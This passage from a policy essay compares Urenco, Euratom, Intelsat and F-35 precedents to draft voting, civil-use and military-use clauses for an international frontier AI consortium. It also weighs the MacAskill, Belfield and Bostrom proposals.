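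The British government first said in November 2024 that it was exploring the idea. According to UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), the government promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its own 1995 moratorium. The moratorium covers only fissile material for weapons, so making submarine fuel would not break it. But the fuel would be pure enough for a bomb, and the Panel argues that Britain would have to find a way to prove that none of it went into warheads.

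### What the treaties leave open

Britain could have the uranium enriched at Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst, or build a separate military plant with the same kind of centrifuge. The Panel interprets the treaties as ruling out neither option.

| Clause | What it restricts | What Britain could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Article III(1)(a) | Commercial use of the centrifuge outside the partnership | Use it for defence, which is not commercial |
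| Almelo, Article VI(1) | Weapons use of the shared technology by states without nuclear weapons | Use the technology even for weapons, because Britain already has them |
| Almelo, Article VI(2) | Production of weapon-grade uranium for nuclear explosives by the joint enterprises | Have Urenco make weapon-grade uranium for submarines |
| Almelo, Article VII(1) | Operation of the joint enterprises' plants without safeguards | Run a separate plant outside those safeguards |
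| Cardiff, Article IV | Weapons use by states without nuclear weapons, and production of weapon-grade uranium for weapons in France | Use the centrifuges for military purposes in Britain |

Britain can withdraw material from inspection under its voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so safeguards would not stop Urenco from making the fuel at Capenhurst. Urenco's owners are a bigger obstacle. The Panel doubts that they would let a company founded for commercial enrichment run a military plant, and it considers a separate plant more practical.

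A separate plant could also start with uranium that Urenco had already enriched for civil customers. Laka, the Dutch documentation centre, raised this possibility in junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, citing uranium enriched to 4.5% at Almelo or Gronau. By the standard formula, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, such uranium has already received about 70% of the separative work needed to reach 90% enrichment. Urenco is also designing a plant at Capenhurst for advanced reactor fuel enriched up to 20%, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). Uranium enriched to 19.75% has already received about 90% of the separative work needed to reach that same level.

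### Where the partners could refuse

Neither the Joint Committee nor its counterpart under the Treaty of Cardiff has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member state. The partners could object through ETC, the centrifuge maker that Urenco shares with the French company Orano (formerly Areva). The Panel thinks the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives to vote against supplying a British military plant. Britain could not rely on the treaty's guarantee of supply, which does not cover such a plant.

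The three governments are not equally able to do this. France could act through Orano, but it already uses ETC's centrifuges to make low-enriched fuel for its navy and is very unlikely to object. The Dutch government owns a third of Urenco, so its power depends on the shareholder agreements that, according to Urenco, define the owners' role. The German government owns no shares itself, so it would have more trouble giving instructions.

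The Dutch government did not try to block the request. The foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* that when the venture was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence. Berendsen added that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain's plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

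The clauses above offer little support for the claim that Urenco was obliged to help. A treaty can leave Britain free to build a military plant without requiring its partners to assist. Britain may have obtained a separate undertaking in 1970, but the Panel could not tell whether anyone had written the reservation down. According to a memo sent with the letter, the government could not make further details public.

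The Netherlands is stricter with customers than it was with its co-owner. In 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that exports of enriched uranium outside the EU required a formal guarantee from the receiving government covering civil use, physical protection and any re-export. The material also had to remain under IAEA supervision. Britain has since left the EU, so the rule may now limit what Urenco can send from Almelo to Capenhurst.

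The German government has revealed less. It told Mareike Hermeier, a member of parliament for the Left party, that Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany, according to taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*. Hermeier believes the Treaty of Almelo's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto. It would for decisions the Joint Committee has to approve, but on the Panel's reading, supplying centrifuges to a British plant does not need the committee's approval. In 2019 a German state secretary also read the treaty narrowly, saying it gave governments no control over Urenco's investment and development decisions (taz's *Urenco sprengt Atomausstieg*).

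Germany's assurance covers uranium but not know-how. In November 2026 the German government refused to say whether Urenco's research company in Gronau or ETC's site in Jülich was helping Britain. According to taz's *Heftige Kritik an Urenco-Verstaatlichung*, the government cited state interests and would not let members of parliament see the papers even in the Bundestag's secure reading room.

That month, Germany's draft budget for 2027 included €4 billion for buying stakes in energy companies. Newspapers reported that the government intended to buy the Urenco stakes held by the utilities E.ON and RWE. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that the government was acting at Britain's request and wanted to prevent an American purchase. Both utilities had long wanted to sell, and Urenco's military work had reportedly made them uneasy (cash.ch's *Bund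 könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden Euro*).

The economics ministry declined to comment, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bund will nach Medienberichten bei Atomfirma Urenco einsteigen* (2026). *Gjermania planifikon të blejë aksionet e RWE dhe E.ON në Urenco* reports that Reuters' sources expected no final deal before the middle of 2027. The purchase would give Germany a shareholder's vote on Britain's plan, but if Germany bought the shares to please Britain, it would probably not vote against the plan. Urenco's *2026 News* (2026), which covers announcements up to 26 November, reports no decision on the request.

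Urenco's civil character has thus depended partly on what its owners wanted, because a partner's veto protects civil use only while that partner wants it to. The Dutch and German governments may once have welcomed a strict separation from Britain's weapons programme. By 2026 they were worried about their own defence, and in March the Netherlands accepted a French invitation to discuss European nuclear deterrence, according to the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026).

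### How Euratom and Intelsat drew the line

Euratom's founders left member states free to use nuclear energy for military purposes. Article 77 of their treaty requires the Commission to check that users do not divert material from its declared use, which can be military. Article 84 bars inspectors from material that is being specially processed for defence, or that is stored at a military site after such processing. France could therefore run its weapons programme inside the Community.

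Intelsat's 1971 agreement restricted military use of some services but not others. Intelsat could provide specialised services, such as navigation, only for non-military purposes. Its public services included leased circuits, and their definition did not exclude military customers, so a defence ministry could lease a telephone circuit. The agreement did not cover satellites that a member used solely for national security.

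The rule did little to hinder the main military powers, because the American and British armed forces had their own communications satellites by the end of the 1960s and wanted systems under their own command anyway. Britain has no such alternative for submarine fuel, since it has no military enrichment plant and its American supplier has stopped production.

### Product, purpose, user or facility

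The drafters of a civil-use clause can ban a product, a purpose, a user or a facility. Each choice leaves a different gap.

| What the clause bans | What gets through with uranium | What gets through with a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A ban on HEU allows low-enriched submarine fuel, and uranium at 19.75% that needs little further work | A ban on models specialised for weapons allows an army to use the general model |
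| A purpose | A ban on making bombs allows weapon-grade submarine fuel | A ban on weapons work allows military planning and logistics, as well as requests that hide their purpose |
| A user | A rule for states without nuclear weapons leaves Britain free | A ban on armed forces allows contractors and intelligence agencies |
| A facility | Rules for Urenco's plants do not cover a separate plant with the same centrifuges | A ban on installing the model at military sites allows soldiers to use the civil service |

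Another weakness of a ban on purposes is that a permitted use can free resources for a prohibited one. If Urenco's uranium fuelled British submarines, Britain could in principle put the highly enriched uranium it had been saving for them into warheads. Similarly, armed forces that used a consortium's model for paperwork could devote more of their own computers to weapons.

### Civil-use clauses for an AI consortium

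Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. AI has no equivalent measurement, because the same weights can help a hospital schedule operations or an army schedule supply convoys. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities, but many of these abilities also have civil uses. Mythos 5, for example, could help a bank's security team as readily as a military hacking unit. A product ban strict enough to keep such a model from the armed forces would also keep it from the bank.

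A consortium that ran the model on its own servers could refuse some military requests, such as those to select targets. It could not recognise all of them, because a request for the quickest route for forty lorries looks much the same whether it comes from a relief agency or an army. Armed forces would also be reluctant to send secret plans to computers that other governments' staff could monitor, so they would soon ask for their own copy of the weights. Once they had it, they could retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and the consortium would no longer see what they asked.

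The easiest rule to enforce would therefore be a ban on installing the weights in military or intelligence data centres, with inspectors given a list of approved sites. Armed forces could still use the ordinary service, as they could lease Intelsat's circuits, but the treaty could prohibit a short list of the worst uses. Inspectors might miss a secret copy, so the rule would depend on the security measures that protect the weights in general.

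Drafters should not copy Almelo's clause, which limits only commercial use. Under it, a member could not found a company to compete with the consortium, but it could train a military model with the consortium's methods and engineers. The clause would have to cover any use of shared know-how outside the venture, including by a member's own government. If a member insists on an exception for defence, the consortium's treaty should state it in full, including whether the other members must help, because the Dutch parliament learned its government's view on that question only 56 years after the Almelo treaty.

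How strongly members press for exceptions will depend on what else their armed forces can use. The American armed forces can buy from American AI companies, so they would lose little from a civil-use rule if the consortium left those companies alone. But MacAskill's project would have a monopoly on frontier training, at least for a time, so a civil-use rule would deny every member's armed forces the best models. The United States, which would hold a majority of the votes, would be among the members asking to relax it.

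An AI treaty should also specify who can relax its civil-use rule. Permission for a British military plant could come down to votes inside ETC, and the Panel says it is unclear how much of that the public would see. The treaty could reserve the decision for governments and require them to notify their parliaments before a military site receives the weights. It could also require the parliaments to approve any permanent change to the rule, so that a government alarmed by a crisis could not give it up on its own.

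## Drafting a frontier AI consortium from these parts

The consortium's rules on votes, secrecy or military use will matter only if it has a frontier model. Urenco's founders pooled national centrifuge programmes, and Congress created Comsat before anyone was selling satellite telephone calls. Forethought acknowledges that governments played a larger role in developing satellites than they have so far in AI. The leading AI models belong to several competing American companies, so a consortium has to include some of those companies.

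### Buy, contract, charter or spread the shares

Governments could buy the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that cites The New York Times. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Together they would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly seven times what Leicht budgets for his whole project. The buyers would also take over Anthropic's reported commitments to spend at least $518 billion on computing, about 80% of which it can't cancel. In 2024 Belfield already thought the United States was unlikely to nationalise its AI companies. Buying them at the market price would cost trillions, seizing them would lead to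 long lawsuits, and the government has had little experience of running such projects in recent decades.

A consortium could instead pay companies to train models for it, as both MacAskill and Belfield propose. MacAskill would attract them by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and the project would own the results. Contracting is far cheaper than buying a company, but the engineers could use what they learned at the consortium's expense in their employer's own models. Bostrom, whose rival plan appears below, doubts that companies would find contract work as attractive as running their own projects.

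Congress could also charter a new company like Comsat. It would start without models or staff and would have to hire its competitors, so it would add little to what a contract could do. A chartered company might be more useful as a shareholder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026). At the valuations above, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth $170 billion. But the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which CoinGape describes as a possible model, came without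 a board seat, so a holding company with the same terms would collect dividends without any control over the AI companies.

The simplest option is to leave the companies as they are and let more people and governments buy their shares. Anthropic may have made this easier. Day (2026), in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, an opinion article hostile to the company, says Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $81.3 billion on 18 November. Comsat's 1964 offering raised about $2 billion in today's money.

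### MacAskill's case, and his case against it

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would contract out the work, give the United States 52% of the equity and restrict frontier training elsewhere. He thinks most of the benefit comes from the monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

He only tentatively thinks that such a project is desirable. He published the plan in Forethought as a note from research he doesn't intend to continue, and expects many of its details to be wrong. His own objections depend on the alternative:

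- Compared with an American government project, an international one would be more bureaucratic. It could fall behind competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently, and more participants would make secrets harder to keep.
- Compared with well-regulated private companies, it would concentrate power and might reduce innovation.
- Compared with a project under the United Nations, it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

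He also concedes that his nine founders are unrepresentative and that choosing them is unjust to most of the world's population. These are serious objections, and the comparison with private companies is the hardest to answer, because the monopoly that would let the project slow down would also concentrate power.

### Belfield's partnership on the F-35 model

Belfield's model is the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with several allies. Lockheed Martin led the work, and firms in the partner countries received subcontracts. Partners joined at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. Their level determined how much technology they received, which work their firms could bid for and how early they got the aircraft.

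In an AI partnership of this kind, the US government would make the decisions after notifying and consulting its allies, since Belfield thinks it would not risk deadlock or being outvoted. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could use the models over a network, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the weights, adapt them and sell access under supervision. The partners would start with one cluster of chips and one frontier training run as a pilot. If it went well, they would build a larger cluster, and later draw in private and national projects by giving the partnership priority access to the newest chips.

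Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Belfield also mentions the F-35's delays and cost overruns.

The plan is realistic about what Washington might accept, but it gives allies little protection beyond the ability to object or leave. An ally that left after paying for a data centre in the United States would lose its money, whereas an air force that falls out with Washington at least keeps the aircraft already delivered. The licensed copies of the weights would also give allies something to keep, but American security officials would like that part of the plan least.

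### Bostrom's alternative to a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a treaty organisation would take too long if AGI is near. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies with investors around the world develop AGI under government regulation. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Placing data centres in several countries would make seizure harder.

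Bostrom argues that this arrangement would need less public money than Intelsat did and would not require a new kind of organisation. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom grants that an intergovernmental venture might look more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer one whose profits the United States did not tax.

In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. A treaty approved by the Senate is stronger than those agreements, but Congress can still override it in American law with a later statute. Property is better protected, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate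 owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

But a government that has lost access to a model wants that access back rather than financial compensation. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict foreign sales of the best AI. A foreign shareholder could then earn dividends from a system it wasn't allowed to use. The US government has also frozen foreigners' assets in emergencies, and it can limit foreign investors' votes and access to information.

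Wide ownership can also leave control with a few parties. Bostrom's example has shares with one, ten and a thousand votes, and the most powerful could go to founders and other key parties. If a company had 999 one-vote shares and one share with a thousand votes, the owner of the latter could outvote everyone else. The numbers are illustrative, but founders who want to keep control would choose similar ones.

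One commenter on the paper, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objects that the plan would legitimise enormous windfalls for people who made the world more dangerous. A reply suggests higher taxes on extreme gains, which would reduce the windfalls but not the founders' voting power.

### Which nuclear clauses to borrow

Two of the three ventures dealt with nuclear technology, and critics of nuclear comparisons usually object that AI is digital, fast-moving and largely in private hands. Hatz also reports the political objection that governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

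Some of these objections have answers. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviewed, argues that inspectors could verify compliance with an AI agreement about as well as with past nuclear ones if they focused on chips. But other researchers point out that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights, which chip controls can't reverse. Hatz adds that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

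The objections apply to some clauses more than others. A clause that requires inspectors to account for every copy of the weights depends on a physical property that uranium has and weights lack. Rules on voting, payment, sites and withdrawal depend mostly on how governments behave, so a drafter can more safely reuse them for AI.

The missing consensus also affects who can join. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China could see a permanent American majority in the same way, so neither draft below relies on Chinese membership.

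### A draft with the United States inside

The leader-led draft uses contracts because they don't require trillions of dollars or make the companies give up control. It keeps MacAskill's nine founders but licenses private frontier training instead of banning it. Licensing gives up most of the breathing space he wants from a monopoly, but it would also give American companies and armed forces less reason to oppose the treaty.

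| Clause | Precedent | Condition it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium pays at least two developers to train models and owns the weights. Contractors have no vote. | Intelsat's contracts, without Comsat's double role | Companies want the larger training runs | Contractors' own models are better than the consortium's |
| The United States has 52% of the votes, falling to 40% after three years. Major decisions also need a third of the other members' votes and six founders. | Intelsat's 1964 margin and 1971 limit | Partners still have leverage in the third year | Washington asks to postpone the date |
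| Partners license exports of chipmaking equipment for a year at a time, and renew after receiving the newest model. | American fuel for Euratom, which Washington could cut off | The United States can't quickly replace the suppliers | American firms stockpile equipment |
| Every member may use a stated amount of each model, which runs in at least three countries. | Urenco's duty to meet members' orders | No one government can stop all the sites | Contractors' private customers get new models first |
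| Six founders must approve any move or copy of the weights. | Urenco's Joint Committee | Inspectors can enter the training site | A contractor turns inspectors away |
| Frontier training elsewhere needs a licence from assessors who own no equity. Members put this into national law. | Intelsat's Article XIV and the 1962 Satellite Act | Congress passes the law and keeps it | Assessors approve every application |
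| No military or intelligence data centre may hold the weights unless governments approve it as a major decision and tell their parliaments. | The gaps in the Treaty of Almelo | Armed forces can buy other models | A member asks for its own copy |

The draft leaves out Belfield's three levels of membership. They would suit countries that join later, but founders that supply essential equipment shouldn't have to accept customer status.

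### A draft without the United States

Four or five middle powers would need a different bargain, since none of them has a frontier model to share. This draft follows Urenco in most respects. The consortium would sell to buyers who will pay more for a supplier they trust, rather than try to build the best general model.

| Clause | Precedent | Condition it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
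| Each founder nominates a company or laboratory. A joint company trains base models, which the nominees adapt and sell. | Urenco before 1993 | Nominees stop training their own base models | A government subsidises its nominee's base model |
| Founders have one vote each and must all agree on new members, exports and moving the weights. Managers decide the rest. | Treaty of Almelo | There are few founders | Routine purchases wait for ministers |
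| Founders pay in four years' money at the start and lose it if they leave. | Almelo's ten-year minimum, made stricter | Voters will wait for results | A founder reopens the budget in the first year |
| A founder must offer any new base-model programme to the joint company, which has 30 days to take it up. | Almelo's four-month offer | The company has money and staff to spare | Nominees describe new base models as adaptations |
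| Founders' hospitals, power grids and ministries promise to buy. | Utilities that wanted a second fuel supplier | Buyers value a model that no outsider can switch off | They keep buying American or Chinese models |
| The company installs its chips before it starts training. | European utilities' stocks of uranium | Washington keeps licensing exports | Deliveries come late or with new conditions |
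| Founders agree on the sites first, then award contracts on price and quality. | JET, after its quarrel over the site | Every founder can use the model | Founders count their contracts in each project |
| Founders list permitted defence uses in the treaty. | Britain's unpublished reservation over Urenco | They agree on what to refuse | A founder requests an unlisted use |

### Three things that could go wrong

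*The United States stops sharing new models.* Congress could forbid American developers to deliver their next model to the leader-led consortium, much as the McMahon Act ended atomic cooperation. The other members could still use the models already running outside the United States, withhold the next payment, and let the export licences for chipmaking equipment lapse. None of this would get them the new model, and if the United States already had enough chips, it might not give way for years. The draft therefore limits what partners lose but can't force the leader to share, though yearly deliveries ensure that partners find out early if sharing stops.

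The follower-led consortium would probably gain customers, since it exists to protect them from such a decision. But it would lose any American AI tools its engineers used. A simultaneous ban on chip exports would be worse, because the company could still train with the chips it had but would fall further behind each year.

*A member builds its own system.* In the leader-led consortium, the hard case is an American company that trains without a licence. The other members could not stop it, but an American court could if Congress had required the licence by law. The government could not then excuse the company merely because it approved of the project. If Congress repealed the law, the partners would again have only their equipment and money to bargain with. A smaller member that broke the rule would be easier to deal with, because it would depend on the others for chips and models.

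Suppose France, a member of the follower-led consortium, wants Mistral to train a new base model. The joint company could take over the programme within 30 days. If it declined, France could go ahead but would have to offer the results to its partners on fair terms, as under the Treaty of Almelo. If France ignored this rule and left, the company would keep four years of French funding, enough to finish the model it was working on. It might still lose Mistral's engineers, since no clause can make them stay.

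*A member asks for military use.* The American armed forces could buy licensed private models, so they would have only a moderate interest in the consortium's. The greater risk is that officials could use the Defense Production Act to make a contractor serve the military first, without asking the consortium. Bostrom notes that the Act lets the US government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. The American law that implements the treaty should exempt the consortium's models and computers from this requirement.

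Members of the follower-led consortium would have fewer alternatives, so their armed forces would press harder to use its model. Any founder could veto a use that is not on the list of permitted uses. But Urenco's partners did not try to block Britain's request in 2026, and governments worried about the same enemy would probably approve one another's requests too. With a list, the founders have to argue about military use before they have spent any money, but the list will not keep the model civil if they all later want to change it.

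### Two years is a long time in AI

Intelsat's founders needed just under two years from the Satellite Act to the interim agreements. Euratom took 21 months from the Messina meeting to the signing of its treaty. Urenco's ministers agreed to go ahead in March 1969 and signed the treaty a year later, and it took effect 16 months after that.

AI changes a great deal in that time. In August 2025, according to the commenter on Bostrom's paper, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. By October 2026 its valuation was near $2 trillion. A valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than a model's abilities, but governments that had spent those 14 months negotiating to buy the company would have faced a price almost twelve times as high. The *Blueprint* estimates that the cost of the leading training run grows more than fivefold every two years, so a budget fixed when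 talks began would pay for less than a fifth of such a run by the time the founders signed.

Figures in the treaty itself would become outdated as quickly. In September 2024 Belfield treated training runs above 10^26 operations as the frontier, and 16 months later MacAskill's draft treaty set its threshold ten times higher. Founders should let the consortium adjust such thresholds and tie contributions to the current cost of training.

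Bostrom is right that this favours shareholding, which can begin at once. But work on Intelsat also began before its agreements existed, when Comsat ordered the first satellite. Governments could likewise start with Belfield's pilot under ordinary commercial contracts while they negotiate the treaty. Partners should not supply equipment beyond the pilot until they have signed the treaty, or they will lose the leverage that both the vote limit and the sharing of new models depend on.

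Even a pilot takes time. Belfield expects buyers to have already ordered the current generation of chips, so governments would have to commit to buying the next generation before they had agreed on voting rules.
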